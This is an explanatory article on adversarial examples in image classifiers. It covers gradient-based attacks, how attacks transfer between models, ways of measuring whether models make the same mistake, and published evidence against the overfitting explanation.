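# Overfitting as an explanation of adversarial examples, and why different models make the same mistakes

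## What is an adversarial example, and what counts as two models making the same mistake?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually a photograph, and a change too faint for a person to notice moves the model from the right answer to a wrong one, often with high confidence. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They could find such a change for every image they tried on every network they studied, and many examples made for one network also fooled another.

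Different models often put the same adversarial example in the same wrong class. This is evidence against an early explanation that blamed overfitting. According to that explanation, neural networks are so flexible that they pick up accidental patterns in their training data, which an attacker then exploits. If so, two networks that learned from different data should have different weak spots. The strength of the evidence depends on how often models make the same mistake, and the measured rate depends a good deal on how one counts.

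### Classifiers, losses and perturbations

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ (for an image, a long list of pixel values) and returns one of $K$ classes. A neural network typically computes a probability for each class and returns the most probable one. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used in much of the early work, has 784 pixels per image and ten classes. The standard version of ImageNet, a collection of photographs, has a thousand classes.

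Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that determine what it computes, to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly the output fits the correct class $y$. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes. Training uses the slopes with respect to the parameters to adjust the parameters, and keeps the data fixed. An attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, using the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. For each pixel, this gradient gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if the pixel were brightened.

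The perturbation $\delta$ is whatever the attacker adds to the original input. It needs a size limit, usually written $\epsilon$, since otherwise the attacker could simply swap a picture of a cat for a picture of a dog. Two measures of size are common:

- The maximum norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel.
- The Euclidean norm, $\|\delta\|_2$, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

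Limits in different norms, or on different pixel scales, are not directly comparable. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a maximum-norm limit of 0.1 lets an attacker change all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 each, which gives a total change with a Euclidean length of 2.8. A Euclidean limit of 2.8 permits that too, but it also lets the attacker turn seven pixels from black to white and leave the rest untouched.

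How much a perturbation reduces accuracy depends on more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, and accuracy was still 51% even though the digits were hardly readable. Their adversarial perturbations were about a sixteenth of that size and reduced accuracy to zero.

### Two attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step:

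$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every pixel changes by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. In the best-known demonstration, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that GoogLeNet classified the original photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered one as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The method needs only one gradient computation, but it does not look for the smallest perturbation that would work. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed for speed rather than for an optimal attack.

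Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$, and computes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ brings any pixel that has changed by more than $\epsilon$ back within $\epsilon$ of its original value. (Under a Euclidean limit, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, instead of along its sign.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made this the standard strong attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For individual images, they started it from 100,000 random points within the limit. The runs ended at many different perturbations but reached very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

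Both formulas describe untargeted attacks, which seek any wrong class by raising the loss on the correct one. A targeted attack seeks a class $t$ that the attacker chose in advance, and lowers the loss on that class instead. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the one-step version as

$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

This is much harder to achieve. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* that most one-step targeted examples on ImageNet failed to produce the chosen class even on the model they were made for, however large the perturbation. A single step moves the image along one straight line, and few of the thousand classes lie along it.

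### Transfer

An adversarial example transfers when it was made for one model, the source model, and also fools another, the target model. A "target model" is unrelated to a "targeted attack", which aims for a chosen class. Recent work often avoids this confusion by calling the source model the "surrogate" and the target model the "victim", as in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026). Much of the research on transfer is motivated by security, since an attacker who cannot inspect a model can build a substitute and make adversarial examples for that instead.

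*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports transfer rates from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models, the dataset and other factors. One of these factors is perturbation size. Liu and colleagues made untargeted examples with two perturbation sizes for five ImageNet networks, and both sizes fooled the source model every time. With a typical change of about 23 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, between 61% and 95% of the examples also fooled another network. With a change of 1.2 to 1.6, at most 16% did.

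A stronger attack on the source model also doesn't always transfer better. Wang and colleagues made examples for ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-16, a convolutional network with a different design. Increasing the attack from one step to ten raised the error rate on ResNet-50 from 49.2% to 99.6%, but lowered it on VGG-16 from 54.6% to 36.5%. Some perturbations evidently exploit details of one model that another lacks, so a low transfer rate may be due to the attack as much as to the models.

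### Overfitting and capacity

A model overfits when it fits accidents of its training sample that do not hold for new data. The usual symptom is a gap between its training error, the share of training examples it gets wrong, and its test error, the share of unseen examples it gets wrong. One of Szegedy and colleagues' small MNIST networks had a training error of 0% and a test error of 1.64%. A linear classifier trained with an extreme penalty on large weights had errors of 21.2% and 20%. The linear classifier shows no such gap but is much less accurate because it underfitted, meaning it missed patterns that do hold for new data. A gap is a sign of overfitting but a poor measure of overall quality. Nor does a perfect score on the training set show that a model has learned only the accidents of its sample.

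Capacity is the range of functions that a model can represent. A model with more capacity can fit more accidental patterns in its training data. When Goodfellow and colleagues enlarged an MNIST network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer, test error rose from 0.94% to 1.14%, which they attributed to slight overfitting. The number of parameters is only a rough measure of capacity, because the model's form also matters. A linear classifier cannot represent a function that is constant around each training point but gives different points different outputs. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any such function as closely as desired if it has enough hidden units, though training will not necessarily find that approximation.

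### Counting same mistakes

If an adversarial example turns a cat into a "dog" for the source model, the target model may do one of three things with it. It may still return "cat", it may also return "dog", or it may return something else, say "frog". Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, built their measures on this distinction. They count only examples that meet two conditions: both models classified the original image correctly, and the altered image fools the source model. Among those examples,

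- the unfooled ratio is the share that the target model still classifies correctly;
- the same-mistake ratio is the share that it puts in the source model's wrong class;
- the different-mistake ratio is the share that it puts in another wrong class.

The three add up to 100%, and the last two together make the fooled ratio.

The first condition is needed because a target model's error on an altered image is no evidence of transfer if the model already misclassified the original. Without the second condition, the count includes images that never fooled the source model. For instance, Wang and colleagues' attack success rate is the target model's error rate over all the altered images. In their one-step test above, the error rate was higher on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50, so at least 54 of the 1,000 images must have been misclassified by VGG-16 but not by ResNet-50, the model they were made for.

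Conditional agreement narrows the count further, to examples that both models get wrong, and is the share of those on which both give the same wrong class. Liu and colleagues used it to measure what they called the "same mistake effect". The examples need not have been made for either of the models being compared. Liu and colleagues made theirs for VGG-16 and then compared every pair among their five networks.

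An invented case shows how far the figures can differ. Model A is fooled by 100 examples, all made from images that the other models classify correctly. Model B classifies 60 of these examples correctly, makes the same mistake as A on 25 and makes a different mistake on 15. Its fooled ratio is 40% and its same-mistake ratio is 25%, but its conditional agreement is 62.5%, because it makes the same mistake as A on 25 of the 40 examples that fool it. A third model, C, is easier to fool than B.

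| Target model | Unfooled | Same mistake | Different mistake | Fooled ratio | Same-mistake ratio | Conditional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 60 | 25 | 15 | 40% | 25% | 62.5% |
| C | 20 | 40 | 40 | 80% | 40% | 50% |

C is more like A than B is by the same-mistake ratio, while B is more like A by conditional agreement. Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The same-mistake ratio combines how often the target model fails with how it fails, so it suits someone estimating the risk of an attack. Conditional agreement measures only how the target model fails, which bears more directly on whether two models have learned something in common. But if only a handful of examples fool both models, a high conditional agreement may rest on very few cases, which may be unusual.

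So a result like "the models agreed 60% of the time" is usable only if we know what the 60% is a percentage of. In one test by Waseda and colleagues, two models made the same mistake on 426 of 5,000 images, which is 8.5% of all the images, 9.3% of those that fooled the source model and 63% of those that fooled both.

For targeted attacks, Liu and colleagues define the matching rate as the share of examples made for one model (the source) that another model (the target) puts in the attacker's chosen class. This share is taken over all the examples generated, including those that failed on the source model. The targeted transfer rate in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) is the share among only the examples that reached the chosen class on the source model. Suppose an attacker makes 100 targeted examples, and 20 reach the chosen class on the source model. If 10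 of those 20 also reach it on the target model, and none of the other 80 do, the matching rate is 10% and the targeted transfer rate is 50%. A matching rate near zero may mean that the two models differ, or only that the attack was too weak to work on either model.

### What chance would give

Some agreement would occur even between models with nothing in common. Suppose both models misclassify an example in a task with $K$ classes. Each has then picked one of the $K-1$ wrong classes. If the target model picks among them evenly, and independently of the source model, it lands on the source model's class with probability

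$$\frac{1}{K-1}$$

This is 11.1% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand. With two classes it is 100% because there is only one wrong answer, so a task such as telling cars from everything else cannot test whether models make the same mistake.

This figure should be compared with conditional agreement. The same-mistake ratio expected by chance is lower, because the target model must first be fooled. If the invented example had ten classes, about 4.4 of B's 40 errors would fall in A's wrong class by chance, compared with the 25 that do. The same-mistake ratio expected by chance would then be 4.4%, because it is a share of all 100 examples.

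Ordinary classifiers mistake cats for dogs more often than for trucks, so their errors are not spread evenly over the wrong classes. Two models that shared only this tendency would choose the same wrong class more often than the $1/(K-1)$ expected from even spreading.

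## Why would overfitting cause adversarial examples, and what would it predict?

Training on MNIST lowers a network's loss at 60,000 points in a 784-dimensional space. An attacker who can either leave each pixel of a training image alone or shift it by 0.1 has $2^{784}$ images to choose from, a number with 237 digits. Ordinary training covers almost none of them, so a network can have a low training loss and still behave very differently on nearby images. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) likewise argues that photographs have so many dimensions that any dataset people can realistically collect is sparse.

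According to the overfitting hypothesis, adversarial examples arise because a flexible model can fit every training point, including the odd and mislabelled ones, and its predictions between those points are largely a by-product of that fit. Some of the space next to a correctly classified image ends up on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and an attacker who follows the gradient will find it.

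Overfitting doesn't easily explain adversarial examples, because overfitted models do badly on new data and the networks that attackers fooled did well on it. So in the strongest form of the hypothesis, overfitting would have to give a model accidental quirks that barely affect its accuracy on ordinary images but greatly reduce it under attack.

### Where the idea came from

Szegedy and colleagues introduced adversarial examples by showing that an assumption of smoothness fails. If a network classifies an image correctly, one would expect it to classify every image within a small enough distance correctly too, since tiny changes do not alter what a photograph shows. Their attack found nearby images that the network misclassified. The same paper argued against the simplest overfitting account of these errors. Many of the examples transferred to other networks, so Szegedy and colleagues concluded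 that adversarial examples were "not just the results of overfitting" to one model or one training set. They had thought it natural to expect that the exact perturbation would be a random artifact of the training run, so that the weak spots would move if someone trained the network again.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues summarised the existing explanations, which they called speculative. In these explanations, adversarial examples came from the extreme non-linearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with too little averaging over models and too little regularisation. Regularisation is any technique that discourages a model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, such as a penalty on large weights. Non-linearity would let the decision boundary wind around individual training points, while averaging over models would cancel their individual quirks and regularisation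 would keep those quirks from arising.

Since then, researchers have often presented the hypothesis as a contrast to other explanations. In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) compared a sketch of overfitting with one of the rival explanation, excessive linearity. In *Adversarial Examples*, slides for a later Berkeley course, Levine describes the hypothesis in terms of the huge number of parameters in neural networks, and judges that most of the evidence is against it. Tanay and Griffin (2016) made the main defence of the hypothesis in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*.

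No rival explanation is generally accepted either. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) still lists overfitting as a candidate and calls the cause an open question, and *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) found no universally accepted hypothesis. Gorton and Lewis (2025) also see no consensus on the mechanism. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, they argue for superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) proposes another explanation, based on the high dimensionality of the sets of inputs that a network treats as the same thing.

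### The pocket picture

The networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested were accurate on new images, yet almost every image had a misclassified one very close to it. Szegedy and colleagues described these adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. They suggested that the examples might be like the rational numbers, which are extremely rare among the real numbers but lie arbitrarily close to every one of them.

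Tanay and Griffin turned the comparison into an actual classifier. Its task is to tell positive numbers from negative ones, and it follows a strange rule:

- It returns "positive" for positive irrational numbers and for negative rational numbers.
- It returns "negative" for negative irrational numbers and for positive rational numbers.

A real number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1, so the classifier makes no mistakes on a random test set. It correctly labels the square root of 2, which is irrational, but it wrongly labels 1.4142 as negative, even though that number is rational and less than 0.00002 away. A classifier can therefore have perfect test accuracy and still be vulnerable at every point.

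It is unclear whether anything similar happens in a neural network. Tanay and Griffin asked how training would create such pockets, and the only answer they found was the suggestion that deep networks are highly non-linear. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* also considers it unlikely that networks learn a boundary resembling the distribution of rational and irrational numbers. The comparison can't be literally true of digital images, because their pixel values lie on a finite grid, so two different images can't be arbitrarily close to each other.

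High dimension also explains why random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size, which was the reason for thinking that wrong answers must lie in fine pockets. A random perturbation spreads its length over all 784 dimensions, so it typically moves the image by only about 1/28 of that length in any one direction (28 is the square root of 784). A large, flat region of wrong answers can therefore lie close to an image even though random noise rarely reaches it. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved images along the direction of their attack, they found wrong answers in contiguous stretches, not in fine pockets. Wrong answers are not rare far from the data, either. In *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow mentions a network that classified roughly 70% of random noise images as horses.

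These observations are evidence against the pocket version of the overfitting hypothesis more than against overfitting in general. Levine lists highly non-linear boundaries around adversarial examples among the hypothesis's predictions, but only the pocket version predicts them, because an overfitted boundary can also be flat.

### Overfitting with a flat boundary

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, and its boundary lies at right angles to the vector of weights. Tanay and Griffin considered what happens when the weights tilt towards a direction in which the images hardly vary. Since all the images have nearly the same value along that direction, nearly all of them stay on the same side of the boundary, but they end up closer to it.

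One of their numerical examples shows the kind of accident that the strong form of the hypothesis requires. The variance of the images is a million times smaller along the useless direction than along the useful one. Tilting the weights from 9 to 81 degrees towards the useless direction changes the classification of only 0.2% of the images. But it also brings a typical image about six times closer to the boundary ($\cos 9° / \cos 81° \approx 6.3$), so a perturbation about a sixth of the size will fool the classifier.

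Tanay and Griffin made artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels to show that overfitting can cause such a tilt. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear support vector machine on 5,000 images of each class. This type of model places its boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes. The noise in the left half had no effect on its output. Changing its classification required turning the black half grey and then white, which changes the true class, so the model had no adversarial examples.

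They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, so that no classifier could get below 2.5% error on new images. With regularisation, the classifier got 2.2% of the training images wrong, and its weight vector pointed about 3 degrees away from the line joining the two class averages. Without regularisation, it got every training image right, including the noise, and its weight vector pointed about 87 degrees away from that line. A barely perceptible change with no recognisable pattern was enough to fool the unregularised classifier.

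Both cases used the same data and type of classifier, so this is good evidence that overfitting can make a model very easy to fool. Tanay and Griffin also conjectured that a non-linear version of tilting causes the adversarial examples of deep networks. Their main reason was that the perturbations look alike, which is weak evidence because deep networks are a very different kind of model.

In their experiment separating 3s from 7s on MNIST, the harmful directions were those in which the training images varied a little, enough to separate a few awkward examples by accident. The weights never tilted along directions in which the images did not vary, because a tilt there cannot help fit the training data. This contradicts the idea that the trouble lies in directions that the data do not constrain at all.

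### What two overfitted models would do

Suppose that two linear models learn the same task. The weights of each consist of a signal $\mu$, which both models find because it holds for new data too, and noise from the accidents of that model's own training:

$$w_1 = \mu + \eta_1, \qquad w_2 = \mu + \eta_2$$

The noise vectors $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, so each has a squared length of about $d\sigma^2$. A model's score for an input $x$ is $w \cdot x$ plus a constant, and the sign of the score decides the class.

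Let $w_1$ belong to the source model and $w_2$ to the target model. For an image with a positive score, the most efficient attack of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ moves straight against the source model's weights:

$$\delta = -\epsilon \, \frac{w_1}{\|w_1\|}$$

This lowers the source model's score by $\epsilon \|w_1\|$ and the target model's score by $\epsilon \, (w_1 \cdot w_2)/\|w_1\|$. Dividing the target's change by the source's gives

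$$\frac{w_1 \cdot w_2}{\|w_1\|^2} = \frac{\|\mu\|^2 + \mu\cdot\eta_1 + \mu\cdot\eta_2 + \eta_1\cdot\eta_2}{\|\mu\|^2 + 2\mu\cdot\eta_1 + \|\eta_1\|^2} \approx \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + d\sigma^2}$$

The products $\mu\cdot\eta_1$, $\mu\cdot\eta_2$ and $\eta_1\cdot\eta_2$ are as likely to be negative as positive, and when there are many dimensions they are small compared with the other terms. The squared length $\|\eta_1\|^2$ is a sum of squares, which cannot cancel, so the noise stays in the denominator.

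If $\|\mu\| = 1$ and $d\sigma^2 = 0.25$, the noise is half as long as the signal and the ratio is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. If $d\sigma^2 = 9$ instead, the noise is three times as long and the ratio is $1/10 = 0.1$. If both models gave the original image the same score, a perturbation that only just fools the source model would have to be 1.25 times as large to fool the target model at a ratio of 0.8, and 10 times as large at a ratio of 0.1. The ratio would vary little between pairs of models. With normally distributed noise and the 784 pixels of MNIST, its standard deviation is about 0.02 around the ratio of 0.8 and about 0.035 around the ratio of 0.1.

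The ratio is also the squared cosine of the angle between a model's weights and the signal, so it is easy to apply to the artificial images above. If two classifiers learned from separate samples of those images and tilted independently, an attack on one would move the other's score 99.7% as much at 3 degrees and about 0.2% as much at 87 degrees. Real linear models can be close to the first value. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows two logistic regressions, another kind of linear classifier, that learned similar weights from different subsets of the 3s and 7s in MNIST.

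With $K$ classes, a linear model has a separate weight vector for each class, each with its own noise. An untargeted attack tends to end in whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. If noise dominates, that class depends mostly on random details of each model's training, so the source and target models may well favour different classes. With pure noise, conditional agreement would fall to the chance level of $1/(K-1)$. Any shared signal would raise it.

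Neural networks are not linear, so the gradient of the score with respect to the input takes the place of $w$, and it describes the network only near that input. The calculation is therefore a guide to what independent overfitting would look like, not an estimate for any particular pair of networks.

### The predictions

If overfitting of this kind causes adversarial examples, several things should follow:

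- Examples made for one model should seldom fool another unless the attacker makes the perturbation much larger.
- When an example does fool both models, they should give it the same wrong class about as often as chance would.
- Averaging should help. The average of nine models with $d\sigma^2 = 9$ has the same signal and noise of only $d\sigma^2 = 1$. The smallest perturbation that fools it is then about 2.2 times as large ($\sqrt{10}/\sqrt{2}$), provided the noise hardly affects the scores of ordinary images.
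- Regularisation should help, because a penalty on large weights suppresses most strongly the weights that contribute least to the fit, and weights along low-variance directions are of that kind.
- More training data should help. Sampling noise usually has a variance inversely proportional to the number of examples, so four times the data would reduce $d\sigma^2$ from 9 to 2.25. The models would also become more alike, and the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 0.31.
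- Models too simple to fit accidents should be safe.

The last of these is easy to misapply, because even linear models can overfit. The linear classifier that Tanay and Griffin trained had 10,000 weights, one for each pixel, and it fitted images of pure noise without any errors. Levine gives linear models as an example of low capacity and counts their vulnerability against the hypothesis, but a vulnerable linear model is evidence against the hypothesis only if the model has not overfitted its training data.

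The prediction about data is hard to refute because nobody knows how much data would be enough. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of attacks and defences, cites a result that even a simple Gaussian model needs much more training data to be robust than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. If the same holds for photographs, a dataset large enough for low test error may still be far too small for robustness, and doubling it might make little visible difference. The predictions about transfer and class agreement are easier to test because the tests need only two trained models and a set of adversarial examples.

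### The models must overfit independently

The derivation assumed that $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are independent. This is reasonable for models that learn from separate samples. But researchers often compare models trained on the same images, and a misleading image in the training set is there for both models to fit. Let $c$ be the part of the accidents that the models have in common, at right angles to the signal:

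$$w_1 = \mu + c + \eta_1, \qquad w_2 = \mu + c + \eta_2$$

The ratio then becomes

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2 + \|c\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \|c\|^2 + d\sigma^2}$$

The strongly overfitted pair's accidents had a squared length of 9. If the two models shared 8 of that 9, the ratio would rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Each model would be as overfitted as before, but adversarial examples would transfer between them more easily than between the mildly overfitted models, whose ratio was 0.8. With many classes, shared accidents would also tend to lead both models to the same wrong class.

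Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several extremely non-linear models with excess capacity should consistently label unfamiliar points in the same way. One possible answer is that the models all picked up the same accidents from a shared training set. Their agreement is strong evidence against accidents that arise separately in each model, for instance from random initial weights or the order of the training images, but much weaker evidence against accidents of the shared data. Szegedy and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on the same digits. To test whether this depended on the particular training set, they trained networks on two halves of MNIST with no images in common.

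Using separate halves rules out accidents of individual images, but not patterns that run through the whole collection. If almost every ship in the collection is on blue water, blue will be associated with ships in both halves. But that association also holds for test images from the same collection, so a model that relies on it has not overfitted in the sense of fitting accidents of its sample.

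The training method could also make models agree. The training data don't determine a model's outputs across most of the input space, but architectures and training algorithms may lead to similar outputs there each time. Two models could then give the same wrong answer far from their training data even if they shared no training images.

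## How often do different models assign the same wrong class?

On datasets with ten classes, two models that both misclassify an adversarial example usually give it the same wrong class. With a thousand classes, the rate in the main experiment was between 13% and 43%, depending on the models and the attack. Both rates are far above chance, which is 11% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand. The first experiments on transfer counted errors without recording the class, but they included a control that the later ones lack, in which some of the models learned from separate images.

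### Shared errors on MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues trained six classifiers on the same MNIST digits. Three were linear, with a weak, medium or strong penalty on large weights. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers, with 100 units per layer in one and 200 in the other. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input. For each classifier, they looked for the smallest perturbations that would change its answers. Their method minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss on some wrong class, and adjusts the weighting until the perturbation is barely enough to change the answer. They then gave the altered training images to the other five classifiers.

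The table gives the share of altered images that each classifier got wrong. Size is the root mean square change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Examples made for | Size | Linear, weak penalty | Linear, medium | Linear, strong | Network, 100 units | Network, 200 units | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak penalty | 0.062 | 100% | 11.7% | 22.7% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Linear, medium | 0.1 | 87.1% | 100% | 35.2% | 35.9% | 27.3% | 9.8% |
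| Linear, strong | 0.14 | 71.9% | 76.2% | 100% | 48.1% | 47% | 34.4% |
| Network, 100 units | 0.058 | 28.9% | 13.7% | 21.1% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Network, 200 units | 0.065 | 38.2% | 14% | 23.8% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 16% | 24.8% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| *Random noise* | 0.1 | 5% | 10.1% | 18.3% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
| *Unaltered training images* | 0 | 6.7% | 10% | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |

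Some of these error rates are not evidence of transfer. The linear classifier with the strong penalty misclassified 21% to 25% of the examples made for the two networks and the autoencoder, but it also misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered images. The columns for the two networks are easier to interpret because those networks made no errors on unaltered training images or on images with random noise. Their error rates on other classifiers' examples ranged from 2% to 48%. The highest rates were on examples made for the linear classifiers with the medium and strong penalties. Those examples also had the largest perturbations, so it is impossible to tell from the table how much of the difference is due to the type of model. Differences of two or three percentage points probably mean nothing. Two of the linear classifiers made fewer errors on images with random noise than on unaltered images,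 presumably because of sampling error.

All six classifiers learned from the same 60,000 images. In another experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks on the first half, A with hidden layers of 100 and 100 units and A′ with hidden layers of 123 and 456. A third network, B, had the same layers as A but learned from the second half. Each network misclassified about 2% of ordinary test images. This time the adversarial examples came from test images, which none of the networks had seen in training. Since the smallest perturbations rarely transferred, the researchers also tested perturbations enlarged to a size of 0.1, about 1.6 to 1.7 times the original.

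| Made for | Tried on | Training images | Error, smallest perturbation (about 0.06) | Error, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A′ | same half | 26.2% | 98% |
| A′ | A | same half | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | B | separate halves | 5.9% | 43% |
| A′ | B | separate halves | 5.1% | 22% |
| B | A | separate halves | 8.2% | 27% |
| B | A′ | separate halves | 8.2% | 50% |
| *Random noise* | all three | | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

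Enlarged perturbations made for a model trained on one half of the data caused models trained on the other half to misclassify 22% to 50% of the images, roughly ten to twenty times as many as random noise of the same size. The two halves had no images in common, so quirks of individual training images cannot explain these shared errors. This rules out the simplest account of how overfitting could produce adversarial examples that transfer between models.

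In this experiment, changing the training images reduced transfer much more than changing the architecture did. The enlarged perturbations made for A fooled A′, a network with different layers, 98% of the time. They fooled B, which had the same layers as A but was trained on other images, only 43% of the time. The comparison includes only three networks, but the drop is large and appears for both networks trained on the first half of the images.

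The linear calculation in the previous section implies that, for two models that score the original image equally, an enlargement of 1.6 to 1.7 is enough to fool the target when the ratio of the target's score change to the source's is at least about 0.6. The ratio would then have been above 0.6 for nearly all images when the networks shared a training half, and below it for at least half of the images when they did not. Strongly overfitted networks, with a ratio near 0.1, would hardly ever have fooled each other at this size. The results therefore suggest a mixture of a signal that both halves contain, accidents that networks share when they share images, and accidents that differ from network to network. The figure of 0.6 is only a rough guide because the networks are not linear.

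The same calculation explains why the smallest perturbations transferred so rarely. Their transfer rate between halves was 5% to 8%, and about 2% of the unaltered images were already misclassified. A perturbation that stops just past the source model's boundary will fail on any target model whose boundary is slightly further away, even if the two models are nearly identical.

Neither table shows whether the classifiers agreed on the class.

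### The same wrong digit

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues recorded which class each model assigned, also on MNIST. They made adversarial examples for a deep maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, and gave them to two much simpler models. One was softmax regression, a linear classifier for several classes. The other was a shallow radial basis function (RBF) network, which responds strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern.

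Among the examples that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression gave the same wrong digit for 54.6% and the RBF network for 16.0%. Those are same-mistake ratios. Among the examples that both models in a pair got wrong, softmax regression agreed with the maxout network on 84.6% and the RBF network did so on 54.3%. Dividing the first kind of figure by the second gives the share of examples that fooled each target model:

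$$\frac{54.6\%}{84.6\%} \approx 65\%, \qquad \frac{16.0\%}{54.3\%} \approx 29\%$$

The rest of the breakdown follows by subtraction.

| Target model | Unfooled | Same mistake | Different mistake | Conditional agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 35% | 55% | 10% | 84.6% |
| RBF network | 71% | 16% | 13% | 54.3% |

A model fooled 29% of the time would have a same-mistake ratio of only about 3.3% by chance, so the RBF network agreed with the maxout network about five times as often as expected by chance. The RBF network also assigned the same wrong class as softmax regression on 53.6% of the examples both misclassified, even though the examples weren't made for either model.

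The overfitting hypothesis has particular trouble explaining the result for softmax regression. On MNIST, this model has only 7,840 weights, one for each combination of pixel and digit. Szegedy and colleagues trained a similar linear classifier with a weak penalty, and it hardly overfitted, with a training error of 6.7% and a test error of 7.4%. If the maxout network's wrong answers came from accidents that only a very flexible model can fit, we would not expect a linear model to give the same ones. Goodfellow and colleagues ran the test because they suspected that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers.

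The paper does not report the size of the perturbation, the number of examples in this test, or whether the two target models classified the original digits correctly. A linear classifier with a 7% error rate on ordinary digits will have misclassified some of them before the attack. That could account for a few percentage points of the 65%, but not for most of it. Resemblances between particular digits, such as 4 and 9, could also have raised the agreement above 11%.

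### A thousand classes

If two models spread their wrong answers evenly over a thousand classes, they would almost never agree. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014), Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune measured agreement between two ImageNet networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. For each network, they used an evolutionary algorithm to build 1,000 images from scratch, most of them unrecognisable to people, which the network nevertheless placed in a definite class. AlexNet gave 20.7% of GoogLeNet's images the same class as GoogLeNet did, and GoogLeNet gave 17.3% of AlexNet's images the same class as AlexNet did. Unlike the usual adversarial examples, these images did not start as photographs of something else, so resemblance to an original class cannot explain the agreement.

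Liu and colleagues did the corresponding test with altered photographs. They chose 100 ImageNet photographs that five networks all classified correctly: three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They made untargeted adversarial examples for VGG-16 and compared the classes that each pair of networks assigned. The table gives conditional agreement for three attacks. The optimisation attack took 100 steps, and the other two took one step each, one along the gradient and the other along its sign.

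| Pair of networks | Optimisation | Fast gradient | Fast gradient sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 and ResNet-152 | 19% | 18% | 16% |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-101 | 18% | 19% | 20% |
| VGG-16 and ResNet-50 | 23% | 21% | 23% |
| VGG-16 and GoogLeNet | 17% | 15% | 20% |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 | 13% | 15% | 15% |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-101 | 20% | 15% | 20% |
| GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 | 18% | 13% | 13% |
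| ResNet-152 and ResNet-101 | 29% | 33% | 34% |
| ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 | 30% | 24% | 37% |
| ResNet-101 and ResNet-50 | 40% | 35% | 43% |

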